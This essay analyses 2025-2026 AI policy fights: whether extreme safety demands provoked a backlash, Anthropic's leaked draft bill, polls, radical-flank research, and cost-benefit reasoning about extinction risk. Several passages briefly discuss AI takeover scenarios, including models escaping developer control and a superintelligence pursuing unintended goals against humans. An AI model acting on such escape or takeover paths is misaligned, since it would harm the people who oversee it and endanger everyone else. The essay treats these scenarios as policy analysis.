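Sanders and Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence in September 2026. Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November, though many other issues affected the result, so it can't be read as a verdict on AI. By early December Congress had before it three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. This suggests that sweeping demands don't reliably prevent progress, since a backlash against the proposed ban should have made lawmakers more cautious. But it is poor evidence that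 such demands help, because the summer's incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, probably had a much larger effect than the proposed ban did.

### Other causes of the turn

Almost twenty months passed between the pause letter and Trump's election, and several other things could explain the turn.

One possible explanation for the turn in policy is the change of government. The Republican platform complained that Biden's executive order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI, but it didn't mention pauses or extinction. A party that wanted to undo its opponent's work had reason to repeal the order regardless of what Yudkowsky had written in *Time*. But the new administration could have replaced the order with safety rules of its own, so the election explains the timing of the turn better than its direction.

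Competition with China is another factor. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump took office, and a week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. If a rival is close behind, any delay can seem to risk losing the lead, whether it comes from a ban or from a modest testing rule. The administration can't have been motivated only by fear of China, though, because it later let Nvidia sell China some of the chips that its own controls had blocked.

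Mowshowitz thinks the backlash was "primarily due to a coordinated effort by power and economic interests", helped by the passage of time without a disaster. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups also amplified a wave of online attacks on AI safety advocates in September 2026. Johnston infers this from signs of coordination, and concedes that many well-funded groups promote the opposite message.

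Leading the Future can't have caused the 2024 election result or the repeal of Biden's executive order, because it didn't exist yet. But the lobbying against SB 1047 came early enough to have had an effect.

Amodei gave a fuller account in a post on X on 7 December 2026. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, includes the whole post in translation. He recalls that all the big companies loathed SB 1047 far more than they usually dislike legislation. His impression is that safety advocates pushed too strong a bill, made it too tribal on social media, and unintentionally strengthened a lasting coalition against regulation that did much to shape the politics of 2025 and 2026.

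If that is right, the extreme demands did their damage by provoking industry lobbying, and Amodei and Mowshowitz are describing two stages of the same process. They disagree about whether the industry would have organised anyway, and it probably would have. The first politician Leading the Future targeted for defeat was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, and the 2025 attempts at federal preemption threatened modest transparency laws along with other laws. Companies and investors had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, so they had a motive to organise even without a call for air strikes. Extreme demands may well have made the coalition larger and angrier, but there is little evidence that they were its main cause.

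### Did moderation win anyone over?

Amodei's experience with SB 1047 fits poorly with the third premise. He says he spent many hours a day on the bill for several weeks, wrote several alternative structures for it, and drafted most of the letter in which Anthropic proposed amendments. Anthropic then tried to get other companies to soften their opposition. He thinks this almost worked, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict. One investor threatened Anthropic in language that Amodei compares to the Mafia's.

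SB 53 is better evidence for his view. Anthropic had helped with a stronger draft, and he says the bill's author, Senator Wiener, had to compromise until at least one other large AI company was willing to be neutral. Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, then signed the weaker bill. But SB 1047 also helped SB 53 succeed. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on frontier AI, and Wiener used their June 2025 report in writing SB 53. A moderate bill introduced first might have received less attention and had no expert report to draw on.

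Anthropic was also attacked despite its moderate position. In October 2025, weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. Amodei believes that parts of the government were hostile to Anthropic partly because it kept pushing for state laws. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says his November 2026 proposals, which still reject a pause, met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Moderate bills do seem to pass more easily, but that doesn't show that moderate demands avoid a backlash.

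### What the public wanted

Polls show little sign that the public was put off by the idea of slowing AI down. In April 2023 YouGov told about 20,800 American adults about the pause letter and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69 percent said they would. The question described the signatories' fears and gave no argument against a pause, which probably raised the figure. A smaller survey the same month, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found 51 percent in favour and 25 percent against.

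Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with US-China competition, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Eighty percent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Some of the 80 percent may have cared about their personal data rather than catastrophes.

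In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favoured the status quo of fast, unregulated development. The 64 percent combines supporters of a permanent ban with people who would accept proof of safety, so it doesn't measure how many want a ban like the one Sanders proposed. The institute also had a stake in the result, since it published a statement that October calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

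A March 2026 NBC News poll found that a majority of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. This question measured attitudes toward AI rather than support for a specific policy.

These surveys measure whether people agree with a proposal, but not how much it matters to them. A voter can support a pause and still choose a candidate because of food prices, while an investor with a billion dollars in AI companies will care mostly about AI policy. This may be why politicians turned against AI safety when most voters hadn't. Any backlash was therefore mainly among politicians, investors and commentators, whom these polls don't measure separately.

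### Research on radical flanks

Sociologists call a movement's extreme wing its radical flank. It can help the moderates by making them look reasonable by comparison, or hurt them by making the whole movement look unreasonable. Amodei's argument depends on the harm being greater than the help.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group changes support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and a preregistered one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group. The researchers varied how radical the second group's aims and tactics were, and kept the description of the moderate group the same. When the second group used radical tactics, people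 saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more.

Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but a radical agenda did not. In the AI debate, the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay made radical demands by ordinary means, so the experiments provide no evidence that the letter and essay helped or hurt the moderates.

The experiments are also limited because participants reported their support immediately after reading a short description, whereas a real campaign lasts for years, and because nobody was organising against the movement. If a radical demand slightly increases public support for moderates but persuades ten rich investors to start a political fund against the movement, a survey will measure only the change in public support.

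Studies outside the laboratory have found mixed effects of radical groups on moderate ones. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Herbert Haines (1984) found that outside funding for moderate American civil rights organisations grew as Black radicalism became more prominent in the 1960s. But Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) found that a violent flank did not reliably help mass nonviolent campaigns and tended to reduce participation. None of these studies is about AI, and most concern disruption or violence, but they are evidence that a radical flank sometimes helps moderates.

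### Did Amodei caricature his opponents?

Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei misrepresents the people he blames. In the January essay, Amodei accuses unnamed "voices" of talking about AI in a quasi-religious way and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Amodei keeps "plausible deniability" by not saying which critics he means.

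Part of this dispute is technical. Amodei writes that pessimists assume AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Mowshowitz calls this a straw man. He quotes Yudkowsky's answer that a superintelligence with a hundred goals would be as dangerous as one whose only goal was making paperclips, because power is useful for almost any goal.

One reader of Mowshowitz's essay defended Amodei on this point. If an AI system maximises the sum of several goals, and some goals reach diminishing returns faster than others, nearly all its resources end up serving just one of them. Suppose it values paperclips, $p$, and staples, $s$, according to

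$$U = \sqrt{p} + \ln s$$

and has enough material for a million items. It does best by making about 998,000 paperclips and 2,000 staples. It has two goals, but from the outside it looks obsessed with paperclips. The defender concluded that Amodei had described the pessimists' prediction fairly, and that his mistake was to call it a hidden assumption when they had argued for it at length.

That verdict on the wording seems fair. The example works only for a system that consistently maximises something, and Amodei's main point was that real models don't behave that way. Pessimists expect more capable models to do so, and the two sides can debate this without caricaturing each other.

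The charge is stronger against the slogan that no action is too extreme. Mowshowitz is about as alarmed as anyone Amodei could have had in mind, yet his concessions show that he doesn't believe it. He agrees that intervention should almost always be as narrowly targeted as possible, provided it does enough, and that very costly measures need better evidence and wider agreement. He also thinks the pause letter was a mistake and that several proposals set their compute thresholds too low.

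Mowshowitz objects that campaigners can fail by describing a danger so mildly that nobody acts, as well as by frightening people. Amodei writes about "autonomy risks" where he could have written that AI might take over or kill everyone, and Mowshowitz thinks this gives people who would rather not listen an easy way out.

### The draft bill that leaked

In October 2026 Anthropic faced the opposite complaint, that it had asked for too little. On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that, within four days, the developer best known for promoting safety was on the defensive.

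Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model.

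Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes how much the department would have to prove. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft didn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

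Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model first and defend the decision at a hearing afterwards. If the legal argument took three weeks, a dangerous model would stay in use during that time under Anthropic's draft, whereas the FRONTIER Act would keep even a harmless model unavailable. Customers lost access to Fable 5 for about that long in June, and the damage was modest. When a model could help to start a pandemic, suspending it wrongly is clearly better than wrongly leaving it in use.

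Critics also argued that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already is. It would bar any other federal "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model, and Hashim adds that it would prevent state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply in full. If Cimino is right, the government could still do what it did to Fable 5. The critics' reading fits the text better, though not necessarily Anthropic's intentions, because the words that *Politico* quoted don't obviously allow such action and a developer's lawyers would certainly argue that they don't.

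The draft was also weak on evaluators, setting no standards for them and letting them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, the department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim does think the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

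Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised within days to rewrite the wording on preemption. Cimino defended a court's role as a guard against abuse. He said the damage thresholds came straight from California law, but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

### When a weak law uses up the moment

Hashim's larger fear was that Congress would pass something like this draft and then lose interest. Let $v_w$ and $v_s$ be the shares of the risk that a weak and a strong law would remove, and let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the chances of getting the strong law eventually if Congress rejects the weak one now and if it passes it. Leaving aside timing and cost, passing the weak law removes more risk if

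$$v_w + q_1 \times (v_s - v_w) > q_0 \times v_s$$

Suppose the weak law would remove 10 percent of the risk and the strong one 60 percent, and the chance of eventually getting the strong one is 40 percent if Congress rejects the weak one. Rejecting the weak law then removes 24 percent of the risk on average. Passing it does better only if the chance of later getting the strong law stays above 28 percent. Moderates usually assume that a first law makes a second one easier, in which case they should always accept the weak law, while their critics assume that it makes a second one much harder.

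A moderate law can delay stronger regulation or help bring it about. The 1976 law on toxic chemicals disappointed almost everyone who wanted chemicals controlled, and Congress took forty years to fix it. But Amodei says SB 53's passage let Anthropic push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also says the company played a key part in Illinois's law, which he thinks is the strongest in the country. Of those six states, only Illinois has enacted a frontier law so far.

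Preemption probably makes the biggest difference. After California passed a weak law, Illinois could still pass a stronger one. If a weak federal law had overridden the states, only Congress could have strengthened it, since under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department couldn't have tightened the standards either. The coalition that includes ARI (2026) had already asked Congress in its September letter not to eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

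The draft doesn't seem to have exhausted the political opportunity for stronger regulation. The three main proposals before Congress in December all went further than the draft on blocking models, and none would override stronger state laws. Backlash can also come from people who think a proposal is too weak, and their criticism had moved Anthropic towards a narrower form of preemption.

### Amodei's answer in December

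Amodei's post of 7 December was a reply to Bullock. According to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), Bullock had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about AI legislation but that it was time to judge the company by its actions.

Amodei answered that the draft only put Anthropic's June framework into legal language, because some congressional offices had asked for that. He said he had never meant it as a complete bill, or even as the opening of a negotiation. He took responsibility for the text looking like a finished bill and for its preemption clause being too broad. He admitted he hadn't read it, and wrote that if it had been a serious attempt to pass a law, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. He promised that Anthropic would support the five principles in his November essay.

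The admission is believable, but it doesn't help him much, because congressional staff had no way of knowing that the chief executive hadn't read the draft, and a member of Congress could have introduced it as written. He also insists that Anthropic has advocated the same things in private as in public, but by his own account and Cimino's, the preemption clause was an exception.

His most interesting argument is that court review, which sounds lenient, may make an agency stricter in practice. An agency with unlimited power to block releases never has to follow a disciplined procedure, he argues, so it may end up approving too much. Having to justify its decisions to a judge may make it more rigorous.

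This could be true, but the asbestos case is evidence against it. The EPA had to justify its rules to judges under a demanding standard, and it restricted only five existing chemicals in three decades. The order against Fable 5 gives his argument some support, since officials with wide discretion acted on disputed evidence and reversed themselves within weeks. But those officials were too hasty rather than too lenient. A power to suspend a model immediately, with a court hearing soon afterwards, would provide the discipline he wants without leaving a dangerous model in use during the litigation.

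### Two opposite charges of self-interest

The December post drew nearly 1.9 million views and a lot of anger, much of it because the head of a private company was drafting laws at all. The critics who think Anthropic is acting in its own interest disagree about how it benefits.

Some say Anthropic wants heavy rules to shut out competitors, a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the independent tests Amodei wants, that a ten-person start-up couldn't cope with the compliance rules, and that limits on open models would push customers towards paying for Anthropic's. He compares this to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones. Masnick (2026) notes that Anthropic,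 which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign a July letter defending such models, even after OpenAI and Google reconsidered and signed. Nvidia, which organised the letter, has its own interest in many companies running models on its chips.

Miller's start-up is a poor example because the duties in Anthropic's June framework (2026) would fall only on companies with very large revenues or research budgets, so they would affect small firms mainly indirectly. His point about open models is better. If the government blocked a powerful open model, every small company that had planned to build on it would have to find another supplier, and Anthropic would gain some of those customers.

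Other critics say Anthropic wants light rules to protect itself. Hashim thinks the draft came from a company that had suffered from a capricious government and was trying to prevent a repeat. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, combines the two charges. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and would change if they hindered the company. The evaluators inside each company, for example, would work beside much better-paid employees doing similar work, and many would eventually apply for jobs there.

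Amodei says he read public choice economics in 2024 to see whether the charge of regulatory capture held up. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that the critics' version makes almost no sense for AI. The post doesn't explain why. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, offers more evidence. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Several company leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. This is good evidence that the fear is genuine, but leaders who sincerely fear AI could still shape regulation to suit their own companies.

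Better evidence would come from the details of bills and from what happens after they pass. The charge that Anthropic supports regulation to shut out competitors would be stronger if the company lobbied to lower thresholds until they covered small rivals, or backed costly duties that it already met and that did little for safety. The charge would also be stronger if new developers gave up after a law passed and named its costs as the reason. So far Anthropic has supported exemptions for small companies, which counts against the charge, though its position on open models could still support it.

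Evidence for the charge about light rules would be a pattern of private drafts that are weaker than the company's public positions, or of opposition to bills that contain what it says it wants. The October draft is one such case. A company could also ask for duties that burden its rivals more than itself while resisting those that would stop its own releases. Amodei has said Anthropic will support bills or propose amendments according to how well the bills fit his November principles. Those principles include a government power to block even a company's internal use of its own models, so Anthropic's amendments to the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts should be a fair test.

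## The argument from what is at stake

Campaigners can provoke a backlash and still be right about the danger. Even if Amodei is correct that extreme demands fail politically, extreme measures might be justified if a government were able to adopt them. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei treats extinction as a serious possibility but is careful not to ask for anything too burdensome. Someone who thinks everyone's life is at stake can reasonably ask what burden would be too great.

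### The case for sweeping measures

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI developers train a model until it performs well rather than designing its behaviour piece by piece, so nobody can choose exactly what it will end up pursuing. They argue that a superintelligence would probably pursue something nobody intended, and that people would lose a contest with it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives their conclusion as a prediction that humans lose control by default. Engineers could not learn from this failure, as they usually do, because nobody would survive it.

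The argument for a sweeping measure has four premises.

1. Extinction through AI is a real possibility.
2. Extinction is irreversible and incomparably worse than anything else a policy could cause.
3. The measure, such as an enforced worldwide ban on building superintelligence, would make extinction less likely.
4. The measure's costs are smaller, and people could recover from them.

Much of the argument's force comes from the contrast between the second and fourth premises. Governments can lift a ban that proves unnecessary, with the loss of some years of progress, but nobody can correct the mistake of failing to impose a ban that was needed.

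Yudkowsky and Soares go well beyond the first premise, since they think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Kraus (2025), reviewing their book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers important parts of that case unsettled. But the argument doesn't need near-certainty, because Amodei's more moderate view, that the risk is real but not inevitable, is enough for the first premise.

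The higher estimate does affect which measures seem worth having. Yudkowsky has said that anything short of a treaty shutting AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. This makes sense if the first superintelligence kills everyone no matter who builds it, because a rule that binds only some developers would only change who builds it first. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent has much more reason to value better testing.

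To support the third premise, Yudkowsky and Soares rely partly on leaders' self-interest. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book, argues that leaders who expected to die along with their children would sincerely keep to a treaty and help enforce it. That is plausible for leaders who are convinced of the danger, but it gives much less reason to expect compliance from a leader who thinks the risk is 2 percent and the prize is world dominance.

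### What a small reduction in risk is worth

The argument can be expressed in money, using the method that American agencies already apply to road safety and air pollution. The method starts from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one of them would be saved. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. They estimate it by asking people directly, or from the extra pay for dangerous jobs and the prices of products such as smoke alarms.

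There are about 330 million Americans. If a measure lowers the chance that all of them die by 0.1 percentage point, its value is

$$330{,}000{,}000 \times \$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = \$3.3 \text{ trillion}$$

The $3.3 trillion is $10,000 for each American, or about 12 percent of a year's national income. The calculation excludes future generations and the other 96 percent of humanity. Any measure that achieved the reduction for less than $3.3 trillion would pass, including some very burdensome ones.

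Those stakes would change the result of the hypothetical comparison between licensing and a halt. In that comparison, the halt was worth its extra $190 billion a year only if the catastrophe would cost at least about $32 trillion. On this valuation, the death of every American would cost $3.3 quadrillion, about a hundred times as much. The halt would then be worth the extra money even if it lowered the yearly probability of catastrophe by only 1 in 17,000 more than licensing did.

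The method works less well for large risks. At the same rate, people would pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1 percent chance of death and $1 million each to avoid a 10 percent chance, but most people don't have $1 million. The method also treats extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths, although many people think it is worse. The larger problem is that estimates of a measure's effect on the risk of extinction, such as the 0.1 point here, usually come from somebody's judgement, whereas the population and the value of a life come from data.

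### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same method to a wider set of dangers, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war, and 3 percent and 10 percent for existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic and from AI, respectively. If the risks are independent and constant over time, the combined risk is about 17 percent for the century and 1.85 percent for a decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

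Shulman and Thornley propose a package of precautions that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe might leave some people alive, they put each American's chance of dying in one at five in nine. The package would then save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then suppose the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets all the benefit after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions they find more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than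 twenty times the cost.

These results strongly support spending more on catastrophic risks, but give much weaker support for a ban on AI development. Most of the package concerns biology, such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network for detecting new pathogens in wastewater. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion total. Their evidence that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points is also thin. They ask the reader to imagine thousands of worlds like ours, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand.

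Shulman and Thornley also set a limit on the argument from what is at stake, which supporters of sweeping measures often leave out. Some philosophers argue that extinction is uniquely bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future people from living good lives. Shulman and Thornley reply that a government acting on this view would have to impose extreme burdens on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. It might cut Social Security and medical care, pay researchers to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would not accept such policies. Cost-benefit analysis would not justify them either, because it limits spending to roughly what people's own safety is worth to them. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points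 would be too expensive for the United States alone, though several countries could sensibly share the cost.

### Growth against extinction

A ban also has a cost that a spending programme doesn't, because people would lose whatever the forbidden technology would have given them. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. In the simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate $g$ of 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a chance $\delta$ of killing everyone. Let $v$ be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones, an economist at Stanford, puts it at about 6 for an average American today. Another year of AI is then worthwhile if

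$$g > \delta \times v$$

If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the expected loss equals 6 percent of a year's consumption. The gain is 10 percent, so society should continue. If the risk is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent and society should stop immediately.

As people get richer, $v$ rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them and an extra year of life matters more. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, society should stop when $v$ reaches 10. The timing depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If $\gamma$ is 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold first, which takes 40 years and exposes humanity to a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 2, it has to rise by only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years, and the risk adds up to 4 percent.

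In a second model, society runs the risk only once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| How fast extra money loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly ($\gamma$ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
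| Faster ($\gamma$ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still ($\gamma$ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Many economists consider risk-aversion values of 2 or more realistic. At those values, wealth alone justifies very little risk, since even unlimited consumption can't make a life more than slightly better than a rich one. Medical gains justify more risk because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. An AI that doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years would justify a risk of more than one in four.

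These limits apply to a choice between using AI now and never using it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while the risk can still be lowered, so the figures count against a permanent ban more than against a pause. The first published results on pausing in Houlden's (2024) extension of *The AI Dilemma* contained a coding error. Correcting it revealed more cases in which some pause was best, which shows how much these conclusions depend on the details of a model.

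In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead assumes that society will develop AI and asks what safety is worth. The main case has a 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With each life valued at $10 million and no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, well over $4 trillion in the United States. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

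Jones then varied the assumptions at random in 10 million simulations, with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The average best share was 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, however, it was zero. Let $e$ be the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, $T$ the number of years of spending, and $W$ the value of the lives that the removable risk puts in danger, in years of GDP. Spending nothing is best if roughly

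$$e \times T \times W < 1$$

In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would fall to 0.3 and the optimal level of spending would be zero. So even this model supports large sacrifices only if the danger is big enough and money can reduce it, and nobody has measured how well money can do that.

### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

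All these calculations require probabilities, and the precautionary principle is meant for cases in which nobody has good ones. In its crudest form, the principle is that governments should stop any activity that might do serious harm. This version is useless because stopping an activity might do serious harm too, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005). In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed narrower principles that avoid this problem.

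One argument is that delay keeps options open when harm may be irreversible. Suppose a technology is worth 100 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it isn't, and there is a 5 percent chance that it isn't. Going ahead now is worth 45 on average. If waiting lowers the value by 20 but reveals whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 75 on average, because society can avoid the disaster. Waiting can therefore be better even when going ahead would be beneficial on average. Jones cites similar work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that delaying a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible. The advantage comes from learning, so if waiting revealed nothing in this example, it would be worth only 25.

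Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm goes further. When regulators can't assign probabilities to several possible disasters, it can make sense to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. He adds that they should still consider the cost of precautions and the disasters they might cause. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), argues that maximin is reasonable only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, the threatened outcomes are unacceptable but realistic, and the decision-makers care relatively little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum. The last condition fits a healthy person in a rich country who is offered faster economic growth, but not a dying patient whose only hope is a treatment that AI might discover.

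Nassim Nicholas Taleb and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, start from the mathematics of ruin. A gambler who can lose everything shouldn't judge a bet by its average return, because one loss ends the game. If each bet carries a probability $p$ of ruin, the chance of surviving $n$ of them is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If each major model release carried a 1 percent risk of human extinction, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 releases, even though each release might look like a good bet on its own. Taleb and colleagues would reserve the precautionary principle for harm that could spread worldwide and be irreversible, and would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. They don't apply it to nuclear power plants, because the damage from an accident stays fairly local.

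Superintelligence would clearly qualify if it could kill everyone. But Taleb and colleagues also used their principle to argue against genetically modified crops, which suggests that the principle requires little evidence of danger. It also can't be used to choose between two options that could both lead to ruin. If advanced AI could help prevent an engineered pandemic, a society that rejects it accepts a greater risk of one every year. A government would then have to compare the two risks, which requires at least rough probabilities.

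### Guesses as grounds for coercion

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has even a rough estimate of the probability of extinction by AI that is worth using. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a deadly asteroid from the frequency of small ones and the physics of impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI will develop. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which varies enormously from person to person.

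Their best evidence is a forecasting tournament from late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among forecasting specialists. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the forecasting specialists gave figures too close to zero to see on the published chart. Track records don't resolve the disagreement either. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect that a forecaster never gives a probability below 1 percent, however unlikely the event is.

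The disagreement matters a lot for policy. Spread evenly over nearly eight decades, the AI experts' median is about 0.4 percent a decade. Under Jones's spending formula and the other assumptions of the main case, that would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year. The forecasting specialists' median is about 0.05 percent a decade, which would justify spending nothing. Cheap precautions could still be worthwhile at the lower figure, because the formula assumes that even the first dollars spent would reduce the risk only modestly.

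The objection therefore defeats any policy that makes sense only if one particular estimate is right, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides, and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could then be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. The reader sensibly added that such policies should also help if the risk is high.

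They also argue that it is illegitimate for a liberal state to limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that those who want coercion must justify their probability estimates. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a reporting duty. But a company that builds something with a real chance of killing other people also imposes a controversial belief on them, that the chance is low enough. If nobody can justify an estimate, it is unclear why the company's guess should prevail.

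Another reader raises a problem for both sides. Policy depends on how much a measure would change the risk, which can't be worked out from a forecast of extinction alone. The forecasters presumably allowed for some future safety work and regulation, but nobody knows how much. Two people who both say 3 percent may expect quite different outcomes without a ban.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

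If the stakes are large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify a sacrifice. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a story. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a minute chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

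Arguments about future generations can work the same way. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom suggested that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Anyone who could argue that a policy would lower the risk by even that much could justify almost any hardship the policy caused.

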